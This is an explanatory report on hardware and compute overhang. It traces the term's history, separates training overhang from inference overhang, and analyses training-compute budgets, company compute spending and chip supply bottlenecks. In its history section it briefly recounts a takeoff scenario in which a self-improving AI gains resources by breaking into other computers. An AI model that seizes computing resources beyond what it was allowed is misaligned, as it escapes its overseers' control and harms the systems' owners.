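# Hardware overhang and the effect of rapidly rising training budgets on the pace of AI progress

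## What is hardware overhang, and what sets the size of a training run?

Hardware overhang, also called compute overhang, is a situation in which AI developers have, or could quickly buy, much more computing power than they are using. The concern is that spending more money or discovering a better algorithm might then improve AI systems in months as much as ordinary chip improvements would have in years. Writers on AI policy have used the idea to argue both for and against slowing AI development, partly because they have meant different things by it.

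### How a developer trains a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs are good, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

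In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a vast quantity of text, split into fragments called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The training program compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in RL goes into generating the attempts.

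The measured size of a training run depends partly on which computation is counted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on controlling advanced AI, defines training compute very broadly, as every computation that could have changed the finished model. This includes data preparation, fine-tuning (smaller rounds of training after the main one), and the computation an older model used to write any of the training text. Estimates for individual models usually count only the final run, not the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

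Developers have been willing to pay for huge pretraining runs because the results are unusually predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

loss = floor + a / (parameters)^0.34 + b / (tokens)^0.28

The floor is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a given amount of compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. With the best division, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 30 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. This is why scale-ups are discussed in multiples, since adding 10²⁵ FLOP would greatly enlarge a small developer's run but barely change a large developer's.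 The formula predicts only loss, and the relationship between loss and a model's ability to write software or prove theorems is much messier.

### The arithmetic of a run

The size of a run follows from four physical quantities:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters, assumes 40 percent utilisation to estimate how big a machine the largest known runs needed.

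Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

By the six-FLOP rule, that would pretrain a model with a trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens.

An accountant would describe the same run differently:

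training compute = training budget × FLOP per dollar

If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run's 240 million chip-hours require a training budget of $480 million. A dollar buys half an hour on one chip, which at 40 percent utilisation provides 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the budget by FLOP per dollar again gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two calculations must agree, because FLOP per dollar is chip speed times utilisation divided by the price of chip time. Both are useful because either chips or money can limit a developer. It may have the money but find no chips for sale, or find plenty of chips but be unable to get anyone to pay for them.

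The training budget is the money for one run, and a company's total spending on compute is much larger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mathematically how AI development might go under agreements to restrain it. In its model, a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and all uses share the same chips. One flagship training run would be part of that half. So the number of chips in the physical formula is to some extent a choice. A company that owns 400,000 chips and trains on 100,000 could in principle quadruple the size of its run without buying more chips, if it were willing to turn away customers and stop its experiments.

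Better methods add a further factor:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency here means the gain since some reference date. If researchers can now reach a given performance with a third of the compute they needed then, the factor is 3, and the run in the example counts as about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Hardware and software gains spread at different speeds. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a software improvement applies to the entire stock of chips at once, while a hardware improvement applies only to new chips. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips with ones twice as fast, its total computing power rises by 20 percent. If its researchers double algorithmic efficiency instead, its effective compute doubles immediately, without any new chips.

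### Where the term came from

The phrase "hardware overhang" came out of a debate about what would happen after someone built an AI as capable as a human. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might be very quick. He pointed out that processors then ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and that nobody knew how to use the fast machines for thinking. Whoever worked it out would gain the whole speed advantage at once, which he called a subtler sort of hardware overhang. The essay also describes a "resource bonanza", in which an AI that is already improving itself slowly on a thousand processors suddenly gets far more, by breaking into other computers or renting a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky allowed that 10,000 times the computing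 power might make it improve only ten times faster, but he still considered that a large speedup.

Two years later Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman used the overhang to argue that human-level AI should arrive fairly gradually if it comes early and abruptly if it comes late. Sandberg (2010) summarised the argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. The difference depends on whether hardware or insight is holding AI back. If the obstacle is hardware, the first human-level AI will run on the biggest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for further copies, and progress from then on can go no faster than hardware grows. If the obstacle is insight, hardware keeps getting cheaper while the researchers are stuck, so once they have the insight they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently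 argue for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon brought the idea into the academic literature in a 2012 book chapter on the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, briefly described it as "computing overhang". In their scenario, Moore's law continues but the algorithms prove very difficult to develop, so that when they arrive, computing power is cheap and plentiful enough for AIs to quickly outnumber humans. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made hardware part of a general account of takeoff speed. Bostrom defined the growth rate of a system's intelligence as optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). Recalcitrance might be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just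 by buying more of it.

That claim met an objection almost immediately. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the chapter, one participant asked why a project would reach human level without already having bought all the hardware it could use, since hardware is cheap and helpful and can partly substitute for good software. Another suggested that the ability to use the hardware might jump at some point, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining. Anyone who claims there is an overhang still has to explain why developers have not bought computing power that would be useful to them. Perhaps investors did not yet believe that larger runs would be profitable, or a regulation prevented such runs.

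*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defined the older sense of the term. An overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. In that case, a great many such systems will probably exist as soon as one does. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be expensive and stay rare for a while.

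### Training overhang and inference overhang

None of these definitions is about training. They date from a time when most people thought the missing ingredient was a program that somebody would write and then run. Once developers were improving models largely by training bigger ones, the possible size of the next training run became more important, and people began using "overhang" to mean how much bigger that run could be.

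In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, asked some friends what they understood by "hardware overhang" and got several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* he argued that this definition is useless unless we specify the methods, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. He suggested defining overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but he thought it would be even better to avoid the term or define it every time.

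Stein-Perlman's candidate definition describes training overhang, the factor by which a developer could quickly enlarge the largest training run if it chose to and nobody prevented it. AI Impacts' entry describes inference overhang, which is how many copies of a powerful model the available hardware could run as soon as the model exists. Inference is the technical word for running a finished model. One commenter complained that Stein-Perlman's definition had little to do with the takeoff debate in which Bostrom had used the phrase, and devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, returned to the AI Impacts definition as the original one. They seem right about the history, but that doesn't make training overhang any less useful as a concept.

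Arguments about overhang go wrong when they switch from one meaning to the other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited overhang in 2023 as a reason for moving quickly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the reasoning in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this reasoning, if developers always push AI as far as the hardware allows, the smartest systems will need nearly all the world's computing power to run. No single breakthrough can then release thousands of fast copies at once, so society has time to adapt.

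This works only if racing keeps the *inference* overhang small. But racing reliably limits only the *training* overhang, since a developer that already trains on every chip it can get has no room for a sudden larger run. Training a large model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so when the run ends, the same cluster can run a great many copies (devrandom estimates millions for a human-level model built like a large language model). Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that if the bottleneck is the computing power to build AIs, the end of training creates an overhang. Buying more chips for bigger training runs therefore reduces the training overhang but adds to the inference overhang.

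Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Altman showed his argument to be hollow when he went on to build far more computing hardware. This is a good criticism if the argument is about inference overhang, as the argument for racing was, because every new data center adds to the hardware on which copies could run. If Altman had been talking about training overhang, he could have replied that chips that go straight into larger training runs leave no backlog.

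A training run needs chips that one developer controls, with connections fast enough for them to work on a single model, whereas copies of a trained model can run separately, in different buildings and for different owners. So even if all the AI chips in the world could run many copies of a model, it doesn't follow that somebody could train a vastly larger one tomorrow. Stein-Perlman made a related point in the discussion under his post, saying that what matters for forecasting is how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, not the global supply.

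Adding new terms has not always made the discussion clearer. A commenter on the same post proposed distinguishing "pre-AGI" from "post-AGI" compute overhang, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas. The commenter first described post-AGI overhang as a gap between two amounts of compute. When someone asked what the second amount was, the commenter withdrew that description and instead described a gap in intelligence, meaning how much more capable a system could become on the same compute once AI had improved the algorithms.

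By late 2026 the term "overhang" had gained still more senses. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes three: a compute overhang, when companies have moved chips away from capabilities research and could move them back; an algorithmic overhang, when researchers have discovered better methods that nobody is using yet; and a capability overhang, when companies hold back the release of models. This compute overhang is closely related to training overhang, but it concerns a company's research as a whole. In the business analysis *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) lists a capability overhang among the problems that AI companies face because their models improve so fast, and he expects slower improvement to shrink it. Slower improvement tends to enlarge hardware overhang. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, for instance,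 installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does, so a lab that slows down has more compute at each later level of capability.

### When money is the limit

Inference overhang depends on the stock of chips and on how much computing one copy of a model needs. Training overhang depends on the stock of chips and on how much a developer is willing to spend. Growth in training compute is growth in the budget times growth in FLOP per dollar. Even if FLOP per dollar doubled every 18 months, as in one common statement of Moore's law, a tenfold gain would take five years. A budget can grow faster because it isn't limited by the pace of engineering. If the developer in the example raised its training budget from $480 million to $4.8 billion, it could rent a million of the same chips at the same price for the same 100 days, and train on 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Once it got the machines running, it would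 have the equivalent of five years of hardware progress.

So as long as money is what limits training runs, a few executives and investors who change their minds can enlarge them much faster than chips improve. But if chips are scarce, a developer with ten times the money bids up the price. If the price doubles to $4 an hour, the tenfold budget buys only five times the compute. Such jumps also become unaffordable as budgets grow. A project with a training budget of $1 million can grow a thousandfold and still cost only $1 billion, which a large technology company can find if it is convinced. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $1 trillion.

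## How fast have training budgets grown, and what did the money buy?

In 2018 the largest training runs were still cheap enough that a developer could have afforded a thousandfold increase. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to measure the growth of training compute, estimated that the hardware for such a run cost a few million dollars to buy, and that using it for one run cost much less. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only about a sevenfold increase.

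OpenAI's researchers counted the additions and multiplications needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples when a paper described its model in enough detail. Otherwise they estimated the total from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming 33 percent utilisation. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, the two methods give results within 10 percent of each other. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total change is 300,000-fold.

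They thought better chips had contributed, but that training budgets grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, researchers trained most of the models in the data on one to eight chips.

Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so at that rate the largest training run of March 2023 would have needed nearly 4 × 10²⁸. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵, which makes the extrapolation almost 2,000 times too high. Part of the error comes from OpenAI's choice of AlphaGo Zero as the end point of its trend. AlphaGo Zero spent most of its compute simulating games to learn from, and Epoch AI excludes it from its preferred trend as an outlier.

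### Growth since 2018

Even without the outliers, growth in the compute used to train frontier models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. From about 2018 to May 2024, training compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth was faster before then because the field was in a compute overhang. Experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers who saw that larger models worked better could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

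Growth in the training compute of language models slowed in a similar way a little later. From 2017 it grew more than ninefold a year, until around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest models of any kind. Growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. In both cases growth was fastest while developers were using far less compute than they could have, as we'd expect if a training overhang was running out. But there are only two cases, and the date and size of the 2018 slowdown depend on how the trend is fitted.

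As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates each model's compute from whatever its developer has disclosed, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. In the 2024 analysis, the intervals came from refitting the line to a thousand random resamples of the models, so they show how much the estimate depends on which models happen to be in the data.

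The interval around the fivefold estimate doesn't account for models whose size is unknown outside the company, and there are now many of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP five years earlier, so training compute grew a little over fourfold a year between the two, which is near the bottom of the interval. The fivefold figure is good evidence about growth from 2020 to early 2025, but weaker evidence about 2026.

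### What one run costs

Developers rarely publish what a run cost them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated it for 41 models that were in the top ten by compute at release. The difficulty is that chips outlast the run. Charging a model for the full price of its cluster would overstate the cost, so the researchers charged it only for the value that the chips lost during training. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip is worth about 72 percent of its price after one year. For the length of a training run this comes to approximately

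cost of the chips ≈ their value at the start × years of training × 0.32

A 100-day run on new chips therefore uses up about 9 percent of their value, and less of the original price if the chips are already a year or two old. The cost of the run is this lost value plus the cost of the electricity.

For GPT-4 the result is $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A company that already has the cluster can treat another such run as costing $40 million, while a newcomer that wants its own cluster must first spend about $800 million.

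The second method multiplies the hours of chip time by the rental price on a public cloud. Its cost estimates are about twice as high on average as the first method's, probably because large developers own their hardware or negotiate better terms. But the growth rates are similar. From 2016, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the first method (with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 by the second, so the trend is more reliable than the cost estimate for any particular model. The main weakness in the trend estimate is the pricing of Google's own chips, TPUs, which Cottier and colleagues had to infer because Google has never sold them. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year by the first method.

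Epoch AI now puts the growth of training costs higher, at 3.5 times a year. Over five years, costs would rise about 80-fold at 2.4 times a year and more than 500-fold at 3.5. Some of the difference between the two estimates may come from which models and years each covers, since leaving out the TPU models closes about half of the gap.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025, trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a training budget of about $390 million. GPT-4 would have cost perhaps $80 million at cloud prices, so the budget rose nearly fivefold in two years, or a bit more than twofold a year, which is closer to the older estimate. But the GPT-4.5 budget would be $130 million if every assumption were at the low end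 of its range and $1.2 billion if every assumption were at the high end, so the estimate is too uncertain to show which growth rate is right.

### How much more computing a dollar buys

Training compute has grown faster than training budgets because chips now deliver more computing power per dollar. Cottier and colleagues based their depreciation rate on the long-run trend in price-performance, which improved by a factor of 1.38 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), doubling roughly every 26 months. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at 1.35 times a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. It puts the pace since 2023 somewhat higher, at 1.49 times a year after inflation.

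Price-performance improves unevenly, mostly when new generations of chips arrive. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. A developer that bought just before the change got about half as much for its money as one that bought just after, a difference that isn't visible in the smooth annual rate.

Developers have also gained compute by using number formats with fewer bits. A chip can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, and developers have found that training tolerates surprisingly coarse numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that one model of Nvidia chip performs about 1.5 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. On that assumption, a developer that switches gets about 50%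 more compute from the chips it already has. It can do this only a few times because there are only so many bits to remove.

The 1.38 figure leaves out these gains because it compares chips at a fixed 32 bits. In the older data, compute grew 4.2 times a year and costs grew 2.4 times, which implies that each dollar bought 1.75 times as much compute every year, well above the trend for chips. Coarser number formats probably explain much of the difference. Better utilisation may explain some of it too, as Epoch AI found a slight upward trend of about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models for which it had data. This comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly.

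Making arithmetic cheaper does less to lower the price of a chip when most of the chip's cost is memory. Running a large model requires a lot of fast memory next to the processor, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Rental prices can also rise while chips improve, as they did by about 30 percent in 2026, when supply was tight.

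### Dividing up the growth

Rising budgets account for 78 percent of the fivefold annual growth in compute. Budgets grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, and their share is log 3.5 / log 5, using logarithms because the factors behind the growth multiply. The other 22 percent came from more FLOP per dollar, which must have grown by a factor of 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 a year. This falls between the two recent estimates of annual price-performance growth, 1.35 and 1.49, so the three trends are at least consistent with one another.

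Longer runs are already part of the budget, because keeping the same cluster busy for twice as long costs about twice as much. To separate them we need the growth in run length, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.4 times a year since 2020 (1.3 to 1.5) for frontier language models. Spending per day of training then accounts for the rest of the budget's growth:

| Source of growth since 2020 | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
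|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5× | 57% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More FLOP per dollar | 1.43× | 22% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

With the older figures, 2.4 for costs and 4.2 for compute, the budget's share is 61 percent instead of 78. Larger budgets, including longer runs, have therefore supplied roughly 60 to 80 percent of the growth in compute. Epoch AI also concludes that increased spending produced most of the growth since 2010.

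The 21 percent for longer runs conflicts with Epoch AI's statement that training time supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI got that third from a different calculation, which divided the growth into the number of chips (1.69 times a year), training time (1.53 times) and speed per chip (1.41 times). On a logarithmic scale, these factors account for about 40, 33 and 27 percent of the growth.

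Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but closer to a fifth for language models since 2020. For the period since 2018, the share is 33 percent if compute grew 3.65 times a year, the product of the three factors behind it. Measured compute grew faster, at 4.17 times a year, which lowers the share to 30 percent. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since not every model has an estimate for every factor. Even if run length grew 1.5 times a year and compute only fourfold, the share would be 29 percent. Language models' compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which lowers the share to 26 percent, and their run length has grown 1.4 times a year rather than 1.53, which lowers it further to 21 percent. The one-third share therefore shouldn't be combined with the 1.4 figure.

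A developer that trains for six months instead of three doubles its compute but gets the model three months later. Epoch AI puts the practical limit on the length of a training run at around nine months. A sudden increase in spending can therefore bring the next model sooner only if it pays for more chips working at the same time.

### What the companies spend

AI companies now report spending far more on compute than any of these training runs cost. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase of about fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending started higher and has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI also converted the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

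| Year | Anthropic's compute spending | OpenAI's compute spending | OpenAI's computing power at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2024 | – | $6–7 billion | 400,000 |
| 2025 | about $7 billion | $16 billion | 1.7 million |
| 2026 | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | $50 billion planned | – |

OpenAI's 2024 figure is a range because of how the company accounted for research compute. Press reports listed $1 billion as that year's share of a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years, and Epoch AI assumed the company actually spent $2 billion that year. Anthropic's 2025 total combines $4.1 billion for research and training with $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI took both figures from press reports of the company's projections.

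OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than its spending, because newer chips do more per dollar and per watt. Anthropic's spending may buy less growth in computing in 2026. Citing the company's stock-market filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic therefore paid these higher prices on about half of its compute bill, so the growth in its spending overstates the growth in its computing.

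The two companies' totals also aren't quite comparable, because the companies have accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and counts all of the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind its cloud sales and counted only 20 percent of the revenue. Anthropic's spending therefore looks larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both used the same accounting.

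### Why most of this is not training budget

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $2 billion of its compute budget on serving customers, which left $5 billion for research and development. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released, and Denain and Wu put the total at only about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of research and development compute. On the estimate above, GPT-4.5 alone would account for most of that total.

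The other 90 percent paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, a developer repeatedly tests its methods on smaller models to gauge whether they will work at that size.

The exact share is uncertain. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates "training" from "research" in its accounts. The share is also a share of spending rather than of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so final runs probably accounted for more than a tenth of the actual FLOP.

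Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models, one of which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, its share would be about 12 percent. Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell.

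Earlier estimates of the overhead were much lower. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten to one. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers the work behind one model and the second covers all of a company's research in a year, including work towards later models. But an estimate of a training budget based on a fixed fraction of a company's compute bill could easily be several times too high or too low.

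A company's spending on compute can rise even as the compute used in its final training runs falls. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI concluded that the final run for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could get large improvements from the later stages of training, including RL, but had not yet worked out how to scale those stages up to the size of its largest pretraining run. That would have taken more time and compute, and its competitors were about to release new models.

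## What happens when spending grows faster than the supply of chips?

Heavy spending on AI chips can make computing more expensive within a single year, because a factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build. When the existing factories are full, extra money mostly raises prices or moves chips from one buyer to another. Over several years, heavy spending makes computing cheaper, because large orders pay for the new factories and better designs behind the 49 percent yearly gain in price-performance that Epoch AI measured.

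Suppose buyers spend $100 billion on computing one year and $300 billion the next, but suppliers can provide only 2.5 times as much. If the buyers spend all their money and the suppliers sell everything they have, then

price growth = spending growth / supply growth = 3 / 2.5 = 1.2

A unit of computing now costs 20 percent more. At the old price, the larger supply would have cost $250 billion, so the other $50 billion spent bought no additional computing.

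With the price of computing up 20 percent, a lab that quadruples its spending gets 3.3 times as much computing. If it had a fifth of the total before, it now has 27 percent. A university with an unchanged budget gets 17 percent less computing than before. Computing usually gets about a third cheaper every year, so a buyer that had planned on that would pay roughly 1.8 times what it expected for each unit of computing.

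Real suppliers don't always sell to the highest bidder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even if that means accepting lower prices, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the output of memory and wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, so sometimes buyers can't get more at any price. When suppliers ration like this, the price rises by less than the formula predicts and some buyers can't spend their money, so a shortage can be worse than prices indicate.

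### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, from which the company had recorded no sales by the end of July.

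Developers can rent old chips as well as new ones, so the total stock matters too. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers must have added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the stock would grow 2.7-fold, to 53 million. If additions kept rising 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow 2.6-fold the year after, and its growth would gradually slow towards 2.5-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the latest annual growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold, with capacity for running AI agents growing faster.

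These figures fit the hyperscalers' capital spending, which has grown about 70 percent a year. Spending 1.7 times as much money, at 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, buys 2.5 times as much computing. So the largest buyers of chips seem to have been getting the usual improvement in value, at least until the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's price-performance data end. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and their spending has been growing threefold and fourfold a year. The shortage should mainly raise the prices that they and other renters pay.

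The match is only approximate, because capital spending doesn't turn into computing at once. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that only part of the roughly $600 billion that hyperscalers spend in a year pays for computing that comes online that year. A single company's supply can also jump. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and the chips were more powerful on average.

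### Which bottleneck is holding production back

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest step. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a single base. TSMC makes nearly all the dies, and its packaging method is the standard. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The finished chip needs a data center and electricity.

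In 2023 the main constraint on chip production was packaging. CNAS says that electricity for data centers was the most common constraint on building computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI concludes that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited chip production in 2025. These findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the supply of computing power.

According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. They could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but there were few other HBM buyers left to outbid. Epoch AI estimates that other buyers had still taken about 38 percent of HBM in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling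 it ahead of American export controls.

In 2026 the tightest constraints were memory and wafers for logic dies. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent from late that year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

Logic dies could become a bottleneck soon after AI chips took only 12 percent of them, because that figure is an average over several kinds of production line. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest TPU both need the 3-nanometre line, where they compete with everyone else who wants the most advanced chips. TSMC can't quickly relieve that line with spare capacity from its other lines.

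Memory production is even harder to expand. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM reduces the supply of other memory. Memory makers also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. They had reason to be careful, because earlier booms and busts had reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers to three.

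The research firm SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing" by 2026, although a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's production that year from four million chips to three million. Power still limited some companies. Microsoft called energy its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said a few months later that their constraint had moved from power to chips. Construction caused delays mostly at chip factories, whose ultra-clean production halls take years to build. Installing finished chips had become faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

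The bottlenecks also affect one another. If a company expects to run out of power, it orders fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, so chips are scarcer by the time more power is available.

### What prices show

The clearest sign of a shortage is the price of memory. CNAS reports that some prices for DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and that flash storage prices rose more than 300 percent. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. Analysts expect higher prices and shortages to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Much of the extra memory that AI companies are getting would otherwise have gone into laptops and phones.

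Chip supply sometimes shifts from one group of buyers to another. In March 2026, when uncertainty over American regulations held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the company moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to Rubin chips, for which it had firm orders from OpenAI, Google and others. TSMC's total capacity did not grow, but more of it went to American AI companies.

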